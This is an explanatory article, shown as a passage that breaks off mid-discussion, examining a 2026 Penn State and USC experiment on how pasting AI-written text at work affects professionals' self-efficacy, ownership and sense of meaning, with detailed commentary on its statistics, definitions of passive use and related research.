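# The 2026 Penn State and USC study of copy-pasting AI output at work: confidence, ownership and meaning

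## The experiment and how to read its numbers

The 2026 Penn State and USC study is a psychology experiment on how professionals feel about their work after AI writes it for them. Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak published it in *Scientific Reports*, under a title that begins *Relying on AI at work reduces self-efficacy, ownership, and meaning*. One listing dates the article to 15 March 2026, and Penn State publicised it on 5 June. Compared with professionals who wrote unaided, those who pasted AI text into a writing task were less confident that they could do such work without AI, felt less ownership of the result and found less meaning in the work, but enjoyed the task more.

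Lee is a doctoral candidate at the University of Southern California (USC), where Jia and Wakslak are on the faculty, and Yin is an assistant professor at Penn State's business school. Employers had adopted AI quickly by the time the four ran their study. About 88% of organisations were using it in at least one business function by the end of 2025, according to a McKinsey survey cited in Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*. Yin objected that earlier research had mostly measured productivity, or isolation and motivation, and had focused less on people's connection to their work. In their abstract, which appears in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, Lee and colleagues trace concern about that connection back to the debates over industrialisation.

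The journal's page was inaccessible, so this account draws on the university's press release, the abstract, news coverage and later papers that cite the study.

### Two tasks, three conditions

The experiment involved 269 people working in human resources, communications and management, recruited through Prolific, a website where members of the public sign up to take part in studies. The abstract also mentions a follow-up survey of 270 people, which Lee and colleagues say showed similar patterns in tasks beyond writing. Neither the abstract nor the release gives figures for those results, so the evidence for the argument has to come from the experiment.

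Each participant did two writing tasks, which the researchers tailored to the participant's occupation to resemble ordinary work. Participants did the first task under one of three conditions. In the passive condition, they had AI produce the text and copied it. In the collaborative condition, they wrote a draft and then used AI to refine it. In the manual condition, they wrote without AI. Everyone then answered questions about self-efficacy (here, the belief that one can do the task without AI), psychological ownership (the feeling that the output is one's own) and meaningfulness, as well as enjoyment of the task and satisfaction with the outcome. Everyone did the second task without AI and answered the same questions again. The session took 20 to 30 minutes. The release and the abstract don't report which AI system participants used, how the questions were worded or how many points the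 rating scales had.

An experiment can test whether pasting AI output lowers people's confidence in their writing. A survey of office workers would be cheaper and closer to real life, but it could only show whether the two go together. Suppose a survey found that the people who paste most are the least confident writers. Pasting might have lowered their confidence, or they might have pasted more because they already doubted their writing, and the survey couldn't distinguish between the two. Random assignment addresses this problem because, when chance decides who pastes, the groups start out alike on average in confidence, fondness for writing, attitudes to AI and even traits that nobody thought to measure. If a gap later opens between the groups that is larger than chance would produce, it can be attributed to the condition they were assigned to.

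Penn State's release describes participants as "assigned" to conditions but does not use the word "random". The abstract calls the study an experiment, which in psychology normally means that assignment was random. Interpreting the results as causal depends on random assignment.

It depends on two other things. The first is that people quit at the same rate in every condition. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on Prolific in which participants had fifteen minutes to prepare for a mock humanitarian negotiation, some with AI and some without. Of the 1,712 people who entered, 800 finished and met the criteria for inclusion, and completion rates ranged from 45% in one condition to 55% in another. Those who remained were similar across conditions in characteristics such as age and education, which is somewhat reassuring. In the study by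 Lee and colleagues, writing by hand was presumably more tiresome than pasting. If people who dislike writing gave up more often in the manual condition, those left in it would have been keener and more confident writers, and pasting would look worse than it is. Lee and colleagues do not report how many people started and quit.

The other condition is that the manual writers wrote without AI. Ma and colleagues disabled copying, cutting, pasting and dragging during the preparation stage to keep participants from using outside AI tools. Lee and colleagues also don't report whether they did anything similar for manual writing. If the manual group secretly used AI in the first task, its results would be closer to those of the AI groups, and the reported gaps would be too small.

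Even perfect random assignment can show only that the condition as a whole caused the effect, not which part of it did. Besides having AI, the passive group differed from the manual group in effort, probably in time spent, and perhaps in the quality of the text they handed in. They were also told to copy, whereas a worker on the job would have chosen whether to.

The second task tests whether the effects of the first one last. After the first task, participants who pasted AI output and report low confidence may only be describing the task they just finished. In the second task, all three groups write without AI, so any gap that remains afterward must come from the first task. Lee and colleagues report this kind of carry-over effect for self-efficacy and meaningfulness.

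By the second task, the manual group had already written one piece unaided and the collaborative group had drafted one, but the passive group had had no such practice. Some of the apparent harm from pasting could therefore be due to the lack of a warm-up. A fourth group that did something unrelated to writing in the first task would have helped to separate the two effects, but neither the release nor the abstract mentions one. "Later" here also means minutes later, since the entire session fitted into half an hour.

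### Percentages on a rating scale

Penn State reports that passive use lowered ownership by nearly 20%, and self-efficacy and meaningfulness by nearly 10%, "relative to manual writing". HR Dive, a trade news site for personnel managers, rounded these to 20% and 10% and kept the comparison with manual writing. Each figure is a difference between two groups of people, not a drop from the same people's earlier levels. The release describes questions after each task but none before the first, so there may be no earlier levels to compare with.

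The release gets this point wrong in its subheading, where pasters report a 21% "decline" in outcome satisfaction once they went back to manual writing. According to the body text, their satisfaction was 21% lower than that of people who had written manually from the start, which is a gap between groups rather than a change in the pasters' own ratings. In an invented example, manual writers rate their output 5.0 after both tasks, while pasters rate theirs 6.0 after the first and 4.0 after the second. The pasters finish 20% below the manual writers, but their own ratings have dropped by a third.

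Percentage differences between ratings depend on how the scale is numbered, because a rating scale has no natural zero. In a second invented example, manual writers average 5.5 for confidence on a scale from 1 to 7, and pasters average 4.95. The gap is 0.55 points, or 10%. The pasters' average is still well above the scale's midpoint of 4, so the average paster remains fairly confident. If the same seven boxes were numbered from 0 to 6, the same answers would average 4.5 and 3.95, and the gap would be 12%.

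Psychologists get round this with a standardised effect size, written *d* or *g*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of individual scores. Renumbering the boxes leaves it alone. What does change it is how much people differ from one another:

*d* = (5.5 − 4.95) / spread

With a spread of 1.0, the invented gap gives *d* = 0.55, and with a spread of 1.5 it gives 0.37. If scores follow a bell curve, about 71% of manual writers would score above the average paster in the first case and about 64% in the second, compared with 50% if there were no effect. So a 10% gap can be a moderate effect or a fairly modest one, and readers can't tell which from the percentage alone.

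Ma and colleagues asked participants to rate their sense of ownership on a seven-point scale. People who prepared without AI averaged 5.91, while the three groups that used AI averaged about 5.32 overall, which is 10% lower (*g* = 0.42). Every group's average was above 5, so people who used AI still agreed, on the whole, that the preparation was their own. The spread was 1.10 without AI and between 1.38 and 1.60 with it. People evidently responded to AI differently, some feeling little ownership and others a lot, which the averages don't show.

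Neither the release nor the abstract for the study by Lee and colleagues gives the group averages, spreads or effect sizes. Pasters rated their ownership nearly a fifth lower than manual writers did, but we can't tell from the percentage alone whether that is a large effect by the usual standards of psychology. If the spread were similar to those Ma and colleagues found, the gap would be substantial.

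### What 269 people can detect

Sample size matters most for the study's encouraging finding that collaborative use, in Penn State's words, "did not differ meaningfully from manual writing". A study with too few participants can miss a real difference.

The group sizes are not reported, but three equal groups would have about 90 people each. When comparing two groups of *n* people each, the standard error of *d* (roughly, how far the estimate tends to be from the true value by chance) is about √(2/*n*), as long as the effect is not large. For *n* = 90, this is 0.149.

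The first is the margin of error, which for a 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 0.29. The invented 10% gap would then have an interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.85 if the spread is 1.0, and roughly 0.07 to 0.66 if it is 1.5. Both intervals exclude zero, though the second does so only narrowly.

The second number concerns power, the chance that a study finds a statistically significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Two groups of 90 reach that for a true effect of (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.149, or about 0.42. Power is lower for smaller effects. If collaborative use lowered confidence by *d* = 0.2, an experiment of this size would detect it only about 27% of the time.

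Suppose the collaborative and manual groups had identical averages. The data would still be compatible with a true loss or gain of up to 0.29 standard deviations. On the invented scale, with manual writers at 5.5, a loss of that size is about 5% if the standard deviation is 1.0 and 8% if it is 1.5. Penn State reports a loss of nearly 10% in pasters' self-efficacy and meaningfulness, so "no meaningful difference" is compatible with a loss more than half as large as that. Collaborative use probably does less harm than pasting, but it may still do a little harm.

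Even the claim that collaborative use does "less harm than pasting" needs a direct comparison between the passive and collaborative groups, which the release does not supply. The passive group fell clearly below the manual group and the collaborative group did not, but this does not show that the two AI groups differ from each other. Their results can be close together, with one just past the threshold for a significant difference from the manual group and the other just short of it. Ma and colleagues, citing the study, describe lower self-efficacy, ownership and meaning with passive use than with drafting first, but they give no figure for the difference.

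Showing that two groups are practically the same takes a different procedure. Researchers decide in advance which range of differences is too small to matter, then check whether the whole interval falls inside it. If that range runs from −0.2 to 0.2, a 95% interval can fit only with at least about 190 people in each group, even if the observed difference is exactly zero, so groups of 90 are too small.

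The team measured five outcomes after each of two tasks and compared them across three pairs of groups, which makes thirty possible comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two of these would look significant by chance even if AI had no effect. According to the abstract in beSpacific, the team pre-registered the experiment, meaning that they filed their plan before collecting the data. This limits their scope for picking out whichever comparisons happened to look significant, but neither the release nor the abstract reports which comparisons the plan named or whether the team corrected for the number of them. The positive results also form a sensible pattern, which makes them less likely to be flukes than a lone result would be.

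### Ratings, and guessing what the researchers want

All five outcomes are self-ratings. This is hard to avoid for ownership and meaning, because people are the best judges of their own feelings. But self-efficacy is a belief about what one can do, and such beliefs are often wrong. Lower reported confidence after half an hour doesn't mean that a paster has become a worse writer, and neither the release nor the abstract mentions any grading of the second texts that would show whether performance had suffered. People's feelings about their work don't always match its quality. In the study by Ma and colleagues, participants with AI felt less ownership of their preparation, but it covered more of what expert negotiators had looked for.

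People also tend to give similar answers to neighbouring questions. Someone who has just done a dull task, for example, may rate everything a little lower. This is less of a concern here than in most studies, because after the first task the pasters' ratings rose for enjoyment and satisfaction but fell for the rest. A general good or bad mood would have moved them all in the same direction.

A worry that is harder to dismiss is that participants may have guessed the hypothesis and acted to support it. Psychologists call this a demand effect, and the classic account is Martin Orne's. People told to paste AI text, and then asked how capable they feel without AI and whether the text is really theirs, could guess what the study was testing. The second task made this easier, because the pasters switched to manual writing and answered the same questions again. The manual group wrote both texts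 themselves and had much less reason to think about AI. The pasters therefore had a stronger hint about the hypothesis, and they were also the group in which the researchers expected the effect.

In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing the hypothesis changes people's responses by telling it to some of their 2,252 Prolific participants. In one experiment, people divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger. Of those told that the researchers expected generous giving, 57% thought generosity was the hypothesis, compared with 14% of those told nothing. The first group gave 35 cents on average and the second gave 32, a difference that chance could easily produce. In a moral dilemma and an exercise meant to change attitudes towards a group, participants' beliefs about the hypothesis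 also changed without a detectable change in their responses. Across the three experiments, Woodley and colleagues conclude that demand effects are typically smaller than *d* = 0.20.

Older evidence is slightly less reassuring. A meta-analysis by Coles and colleagues, mostly of students tested in person, found an average demand effect of 0.21 standard deviations. Among online workers, de Quidt and colleagues found that telling participants what the researchers expected made no detectable difference in nine of eleven economic games. In the dollar-dividing game, one of the exceptions, people told that the researchers expected more giving gave 0.26 standard deviations more. Asking participants outright to do the researchers a favour changed behaviour by 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations. Nothing in the Penn State and USC study's release or abstract suggests such an appeal.

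With a ceiling of 0.20, guessing could account for at most about a third of the hypothetical 10% gap if that gap amounts to *d* = 0.55, and about half if it amounts to 0.37. The ownership gap is about twice as large in percentage terms and would be harder to explain by guessing. These shares are only as reliable as the ceiling, which comes from tasks about money, morals and attitudes to other people. None of those tasks asked participants how they felt about something they had just written.

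The rise in enjoyment is some evidence against simple compliance, since a participant who wanted to confirm that AI is bad for workers would be unlikely to report enjoying the task more. But the idea that AI makes work more pleasant but less meaningful is also familiar, and an experienced Prolific participant could have guessed that the study was testing it.

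## What counts as passive use of AI

Passive use generally means copying AI's output with little or no contribution of one's own, while collaborative use means developing one's own work with AI. Ma and colleagues describe the collaborative condition as writing a draft before AI refines it. Penn State's phrase, "workshop their own ideas", is broader and would also cover someone who talked an outline through with a chatbot and never wrote a paragraph.

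Ordinary office work often falls between pasting AI output and drafting first. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026), which reports interviews with 14 people who use AI for knowledge work, includes a typical case. One participant writes bullet points, sorts them, pastes them into ChatGPT and pastes the resulting prose into a report, then rereads it and corrects clumsy phrasing and mistakes. ChatGPT writes most of the sentences from the participant's ideas. The participant copies AI output, as the passive group did, but also contributes their own work, as the collaborative group did.

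### Five differences between the conditions

The passive and collaborative conditions differ in who writes first, how much time and effort the person puts in, how much control they have over the content, and probably how closely they check the result. Any of these could affect how people feel about the work. Whoever writes the first draft largely settles what the text will argue. Time and effort give people reason to feel they earned the result, and control lets them put their own views into it. Someone who checks a text closely at least knows what it contains.

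These things also don't always rise and fall together. Ma and colleagues gave some participants a finished AI analysis and had others direct the AI in building one from the same framework. The second group found the work less effortful. AI can also shift effort without removing much of it, since people who write less may spend more time framing requests and judging the answers.

Using AI is unlikely to explain all of the gap in ratings between the pasters and the manual writers, because the collaborative group also used AI and its ratings stayed close to the manual writers'. But the comparison can't separate the five differences from one another, and Penn State reports no measurements of time, effort or checking that might help to do so.

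Three extra conditions would help:

| Arrangement | Who writes first | Effort and time | Control over content | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive use | AI | Low | Low | Optional |
| Collaborative use | Person | High | High | Likely |
| AI drafts, person rewrites | AI | High | High | Close |
| Person plans, AI drafts | AI | Moderate | High over ideas, low over wording | Optional |
| Person reads AI text closely and accepts it unchanged | AI | Moderate, all of it reading | Can only accept or refuse | Close |

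People who rewrite an AI draft put in about as much work as the collaborative group, but they don't start from their own words. If they felt as detached as the pasters, writing first would seem to be what matters, but if they felt like the collaborators, employers could stop worrying about who writes first. The planners' results would show whether supplying the ideas is enough when AI writes the prose. Close readers would differ from pasters mainly in checking the output. They would also spend longer on the task, so a careful researcher would give the pasters something else to read for the same length of time.

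Such an experiment would need many participants, because the differences between neighbouring arrangements are probably smaller than the difference between pasting and writing by hand. Detecting *d* = 0.2 at the usual 80% power takes about 392 people per group. The five arrangements in the table would therefore need nearly 2,000 people, about seven times as many as Lee and colleagues had.

### Hard cases

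Someone who pastes AI output unchanged may still have made more than "little or no contribution" to it. For example, a communications manager might spend twenty minutes on a prompt for an announcement of job cuts, listing the facts, their order, the tone she wants and several phrases to avoid. She then pastes the AI's 200 words without editing them.

The limited evidence available suggests that the contribution matters. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Joshi and Vogel, which found that people writing fiction with AI kept more of their sense of ownership when they wrote longer prompts. Length itself is probably not what matters, since Draxler and colleagues, according to *Vibe Interventions* (2026), found that people felt more ownership when they had more influence over the generated text, but not when the system merely personalised it. The manager's prompt determined most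 of what her announcement told people, so she belongs nearer the collaborative end, even though she never wrote a draft. She is also unusual, since Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found that most users gave it vague, high-level goals.

It is harder to classify a lawyer who checks an AI-drafted clause against the statute, finds nothing wrong and sends it off unchanged. A colleague watching the screen could not tell this from careless pasting. An employer who treated all unchanged text as passive use would penalise the lawyer because the AI's draft was correct, and staff would soon start making trivial edits to appear to be working.

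A study by a researcher named Baldeo, reported by the news site Asianet Newsable, defines passive use by how little people engage mentally with AI output, rather than by whether they or the AI write the first draft. People who questioned, adjusted or rejected AI suggestions felt more confident in their thinking and more ownership of their ideas than people who accepted output without much evaluation. The study is correlational, so perhaps confident people are just more willing to challenge AI suggestions. The lawyer is still hard to classify under this definition, having questioned the draft without adjusting or rejecting it.

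Conversation records don't settle such cases either. Shao and colleagues found that users reworked the output less often and asked for explanations more often on the highest-stakes tasks than on tasks one tier below. They first interpret this as closer scrutiny, but later in the paper as a possible weakening of human oversight. Both interpretations fit because a transcript shows that someone asked for an explanation, but not how well they judged the answer.

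People copied text at work long before AI. A personnel officer who takes a colleague's rejection letter and changes the name puts in no more effort than someone pasting from a chatbot, and has no more control over its content. Few people would expect this to harm the officer's confidence. If it did, the harm that Lee and colleagues found would come from copying in general, not from AI. A condition in which participants pasted a human colleague's text would test this.

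There is some reason to expect a difference. Yin suggests that pasters feel unneeded because they see AI do their task well and realise it could replace them, a worry that a borrowed letter doesn't raise. But in *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked people to judge identical slogans, telling some that AI had written them and others that a human professional had. The AI attribution lowered the perceived meaning of the task by only 0.07 standard deviations. However, those participants were judging someone else's work, not handing it in as their own.

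Another case is engineers who direct coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks largely by themselves. Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), published by the news site Infobae, cites Anthropic's stock-market filing as saying that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. From July to September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic describes its engineers as increasingly directing and reviewing Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. The company doesn't define a "contribution" or give the share of code that goes into use without human edits.

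Nearly all work delegated to AI agents is passive if the test is who writes first. Yet an engineer who decides what to build, specifies how it should behave and sends back bad work has a great deal of control. Whether that control is real depends on the reviewing, and there is a lot to review. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees have started building tools to monitor the agents. People still make many of the decisions, though. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) that when Claude sessions at the company stall, 80% of the time it is because an agent is waiting for human input.

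The word "passive" is better applied to each piece of work than to an engineer or her job, since the same engineer could spend the morning working out a design with Claude and the afternoon approving changes she has barely read. *From Prompts to Context* (2026) classifies collaboration by how tightly the person specifies the task, how much initiative the AI takes and how far it shapes decisions. These criteria describe coding agents better than asking who wrote first, but none of them covers what the person does with the finished work, which is what separates a conscientious reviewer from a negligent one.

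In all these cases, how much a person contributed is a better test of passive use than whether they copied, though copying is much easier to observe. The experiment varied contribution and copying together, so its results are most likely to apply to someone who asks for a text, supplies little and hands it in. They are less likely to apply to the communications manager, the lawyer or the engineer.

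### Delegation, automation and over-reliance

Passive use of AI means delegating a task to it with hardly any instruction or review, while remaining answerable for the work. Managers also delegate, but they often give careful instructions and review the result properly.

Automation means having a machine do part of the work. Ma and colleagues, drawing on older research, distinguish four stages that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and acting. A spam filter automates the sorting of email, but people aren't using it passively, since they aren't trying to sort the email themselves.

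AI companies' statistics categorize AI use differently. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) counts a conversation as automated if Claude completes a task with little or no input from the user. One example is a user asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. If the user wrote the email, they are doing what the collaborative group did in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. Figures for automated use therefore can't be used to measure passive use.

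One of the more reassuring findings about delegation comes from Anthropic, which linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used it. Those with a larger share of automated sessions were more optimistic about what AI would do for their pay, job security and sense of meaning at work over the next year. They were also about as likely as other users to report that they learn more with AI. This doesn't show that delegation is harmless, since enthusiasts may delegate more and people can lose skills without noticing. But even if delegation is harmless, the survey doesn't contradict the experiment, because some of those "automated" users were polishing their own drafts.

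Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, so it depends on the quality of the output as well as on the person's behaviour. Someone who pastes a correct paragraph has used AI passively without over-relying on it. Over-reliance can also occur in collaborative use, for example when someone writes a careful draft, asks AI to improve it and misses an error that the AI introduces.

Over-reliance on AI can lead to worse work. Nikolova and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with staff at a leading consulting firm. AI improved their work on tasks within its competence, but on tasks beyond it, people who blindly followed its output were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Nikolova and colleagues also cite a study by Otis and colleagues, in which AI advice helped highly skilled entrepreneurs and hurt the businesses of weaker ones. The two groups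 wrote similar prompts but chose different pieces of advice to follow.

An employer who cares only about errors should therefore worry about over-reliance, and would have less reason to object to pasting as AI gets better. Lee and colleagues are instead concerned that people who pasted felt less capable, even while they were pleased with the text. More accurate AI wouldn't obviously help with that, and by Yin's account it might make it worse, because people would see even more clearly that the AI could do the work without them.

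### How common passive use is

Of the recent counts, Shao and colleagues' comes closest to measuring passive use, because they scored who led each conversation separately from what the user did with the output. They analyzed conversations held on Claude's consumer chatbot between 25 April and 9 May 2026. Users copied or used the output unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial, easily reversible tasks, and in 13% of those with the highest stakes. Reworking the output was the most common response at every level of stakes, peaking at 60% on consequential tasks.

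People directed the work with AI's help in 72% of conversations, while AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2%. AI did most or all of the work in 58.7% of conversations about making presentations, but in only 4.9% of those about personal medical questions.

The figures for unmodified use could be too high, because users may edit the text after they close the chat. They could also miss some passive use, because a user can ask the AI for three rounds of changes and paste the result without writing any of it. The researchers used an AI model to classify the conversations, and refined its instructions for each measure until it agreed with their own labels on ten sample conversations. That is weak evidence that it classified a quarter of a million others correctly. The sample also includes personal and student use, not just work.

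Other ways of counting give much higher numbers. Anthropic's *Economic Research* classed 45% of Claude conversations in November 2025 as automated and 52% as "augmented", meaning that the user worked through the task with Claude. The augmented share was 53% in February 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land. In the two writing experiments in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), 91% and 83% of participants who had AI asked it for at least one complete draft, though many may have rewritten what they got. Estimates of passive use therefore range from about one in eight to nine in ten, depending on whether researchers count pasting, handing over a task or asking for a draft.

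All the chatbot figures leave out coding agents, which people increasingly use for ordinary writing. Anthropic found that the median conversation producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds in its chat and office products. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the median session producing one had a single human prompt, although the requests were similar. That prompt can be long and detailed, and the user may revise the post afterwards. Still, people seem to hand over more of the work when the product makes it easy, and chatbot data will increasingly understate how much they hand over.

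Chat records also seldom reveal the user's occupation, which weakens them as evidence about jobs. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers instead for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*. They found the highest use in management and professional jobs, and in tasks such as writing and data analysis, so Lee and colleagues recruited from the part of the workforce where the question matters most. Still, adoption is "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers use AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% use it in only one in six.

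Nikolova and colleagues cite earlier work by Bick's team for the best-known figures on AI use across the economy. The St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026) also reports these figures. In January and February 2026, 43.0% of US workers used AI for their jobs, but AI use took up only 5.2% of all US work hours. If users and non-users work similar hours, the average user spends about 12% of their working time with AI, or just under five hours of a 40-hour week.

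Neither figure separates passive from collaborative use, and hours of AI use are a poor measure of how much work people hand over. Someone who pastes an AI-written report in three minutes instead of spending two hours writing it adds three minutes to the total. A colleague who spends two hours drafting and refining the same report with AI may add most of an hour.

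## Confidence in working without AI

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, developed the idea of self-efficacy to explain why some treatments for phobias work better than others. Bandura (1977), in *Self-efficacy*, distinguished believing that one can do something from believing that doing it will have the desired result. A personnel officer may be certain that a tactful letter would calm an angry employee, yet doubt that she could write one. Bandura argued that such doubts affect what people attempt, how hard they try and how long they persist. An officer who wrongly thinks she can't write the letter may therefore never find out that she can.

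According to Bandura, people judge their abilities from four kinds of evidence. The most persuasive is mastery, or having done the task successfully before. Watching others succeed is less dependable, but it helps, especially if they resemble the observer and visibly struggle. Encouragement can raise expectations, though failure soon lowers them again. People also consider their physical state, and may take a racing heart as a sign that they aren't up to the job.

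Self-esteem is broader than confidence because it concerns a person's overall worth. Someone can expect to write a bad press release and think no less of themselves. Skill is also different from confidence, and Bandura stated that confidence doesn't produce good performance in people who lack the ability.

Confidence in using AI is the easiest of these to confuse with confidence in working without it. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes a survey in which Hao-Ping Lee (not the Lee who led the experiment) and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers separately how confident they were in doing a task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate its output. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves, or in their evaluation of the output, reported more.

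A small pilot experiment illustrates why the wording of confidence questions matters. In *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 13 Korean undergraduates write two essays each. The four students who could use ChatGPT for both ideas and text averaged 82 out of 100 for self-efficacy, against 62 for the two who wrote without AI, though the groups are far too small for this gap to mean much. The questions were about the essay students had just written, such as whether they had been able to support their claims with evidence, so those with ChatGPT were partly rating what they could do with it. Song and colleagues suspect that these students' confidence wouldn't carry over to independent writing. Someone who pastes AI text could plausibly score high on these questions and low on a question about writing alone.

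### The result

After the first task, participants who pasted AI output were nearly 10% less confident in working without AI than those who wrote manually, and their confidence was still lower after the second. The collaborative group's confidence was not meaningfully different from the manual writers'.

Later papers don't always distinguish between the two kinds of AI use. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) at one point cites the experiment for the claim that people who create with AI experience reduced self-efficacy. That claim is too broad, because the collaborative group also used AI.

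Penn State interprets the gap after the second task as a sign that returning to unaided work can't easily undo the damage. One short piece of writing is a weak test of that. Bandura recommended that therapists first help people succeed, then withdraw the help and let them succeed repeatedly on their own, in varied circumstances, but the participants who had pasted AI output had only one attempt on their own. Penn State also doesn't report whether the gap narrowed between the two tasks. If it halved, a third or fourth text might have closed it.

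### Missed practice or an unfavourable comparison

One possible explanation is that participants who pasted AI output did not experience mastery. They finished the first task with a usable text but learned almost nothing about their own ability. Bandura expected success to raise self-efficacy less when people credit it to outside help than to their own skill.

In *Delegating Before Learning*, Ren and Cho (2026) use interviews to apply this reasoning to students' emails to their instructors. They hypothesize that a student who writes an email herself and gets a warm reply gains a little confidence in her own communication, but if AI wrote the email, she learns from the same reply that AI writes good emails. They did not follow students over time to test this. They add that lower confidence could lead to more AI use, since students named doubts about their writing as a reason for using AI.

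It is less obvious why missing one exercise would matter to professionals, who have presumably written hundreds of similar texts. Bandura thought that a long record of success protects people against occasional failure, and the participants who pasted AI output hadn't failed. Perhaps pasting lowered nobody's confidence, and the gap exists only because the manual writers gained some from the exercise.

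The other explanation is that pasters compared themselves with the AI and judged themselves worse. Yin leans towards this when she suggests that pasters realise AI could replace them. *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI* sets out the theory of social comparison, in which people who lack a clear objective standard judge their abilities against those of others. Comparison with a better performer sometimes lowers their opinion of themselves. Office writing seldom has an objective standard. AI is also the kind of effortless expert that Bandura found least encouraging to watch, because it produces a finished text without showing a struggling person how to write one.

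But workers can feel replaceable without doubting their ability. A translator may be sure that she can translate a contract and also sure that her employer no longer needs her to. Yin's explanation accounts for lower self-efficacy only if workers also use the AI's performance as the standard for whether they can do the task at all.

The collaborative group's results are some evidence against the comparison explanation. Its members could compare the AI's wording directly with their own drafts. If seeing AI do better lowers confidence, theirs should have fallen too, perhaps by more than the pasters'. Drafting may have protected their confidence by giving them an experience of mastery, or they may have felt the improved version was still their own work.

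Song and colleagues did see confidence fall in a similar setup. Five of their students came up with their own ideas and used ChatGPT only for the text, and most of them gave it complete drafts to revise. All five were less confident after the second essay than after the first, by an average of 5.7 points out of 100. Song and colleagues suggest that the students' own writing looked worse to them next to ChatGPT's version. However, if each student's confidence were equally likely to rise or fall, all five would change in the same direction one time in sixteen. Tiredness could also have lowered their ratings.

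Varying the first task would help separate the explanations. The table compares each group's expected self-efficacy with that of people who write by hand and see no AI text.

| First task | If missed practice is the cause | If comparison is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Paste a polished AI text | Lower | Lower |
| Paste a clumsy AI text | Lower | About the same |
| Write by hand, then read a better AI version | About the same | Lower |
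| Do something unrelated to writing | Lower | About the same |

Lee and colleagues' data could also help test whether practice is all that matters. By the end of the second task, the pasters had written one text unaided, just as the manual writers had by the end of the first. If only practice matters and the two tasks were equally hard, the pasters' final ratings should match the manual writers' first ones. If the pasters' ratings were still lower, something else must have contributed. Checking this would require the unreported group averages.

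### Whether lower confidence is a mistake

Suppose a communications officer who has written press releases for fifteen years pastes one from AI and then feels less sure that she could write one herself. Her lower confidence is a mistake, because her ability can hardly have changed in ten minutes and her past work is evidence that she can do it. The mistake could become serious if it leads her to stop writing press releases.

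By contrast, a newly promoted manager who has used AI for redundancy letters since his first week may assume he could write them unaided. If he reads one closely before sending it and notices that it explains the notice period and the right to appeal, both of which he would have left out, he will rightly become less confident.

Whether someone can do a task also depends on the standard expected, and AI may raise that standard. If the officer's employer comes to expect ten tailored versions of every release by lunchtime, she may be right to doubt that she could manage without AI, even if she writes as well as ever.

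Without grades for the second texts, the closest evidence on which kind of change was more common comes from experiments on other tasks.

### Performance after AI is taken away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people on Prolific. In each, some participants practised with an AI assistant in a sidebar and others practised without it. The researchers then removed the assistant and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right.

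In the first experiment, people solved 12 practice fraction problems. The AI assistant already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. On the final three problems, those who had used AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

Part of that gap may come from how Liu and colleagues chose whom to analyse. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with AI could solve those problems without knowing any arithmetic. They removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, which probably left more people with weak arithmetic in the AI group. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the difference.

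Their second experiment fixed this by testing people on three easy problems before the AI appeared. The researchers then removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. The AI group solved 71% of the problems and the controls 77% (*d* = 0.20), a gap less than half as large as the earlier one in standard deviations. The AI group skipped 10% of problems and the controls 7%, but this difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that AI makes people give up is therefore weaker than the evidence that they solve fewer problems.

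Participants in the second experiment also reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. This resembles the contrast between passive and collaborative use, but participants chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted answers may have been more eager to finish.

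Results from another group suggest that such self-selection matters. The 12% who said they hadn't used the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. Neither group had help from AI, so people who chose to ignore the assistant were probably more able or more motivated than average. All the groups scored about the same on the easy problems at the start, so those scores didn't reveal this difference. They could equally have failed to reveal one between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

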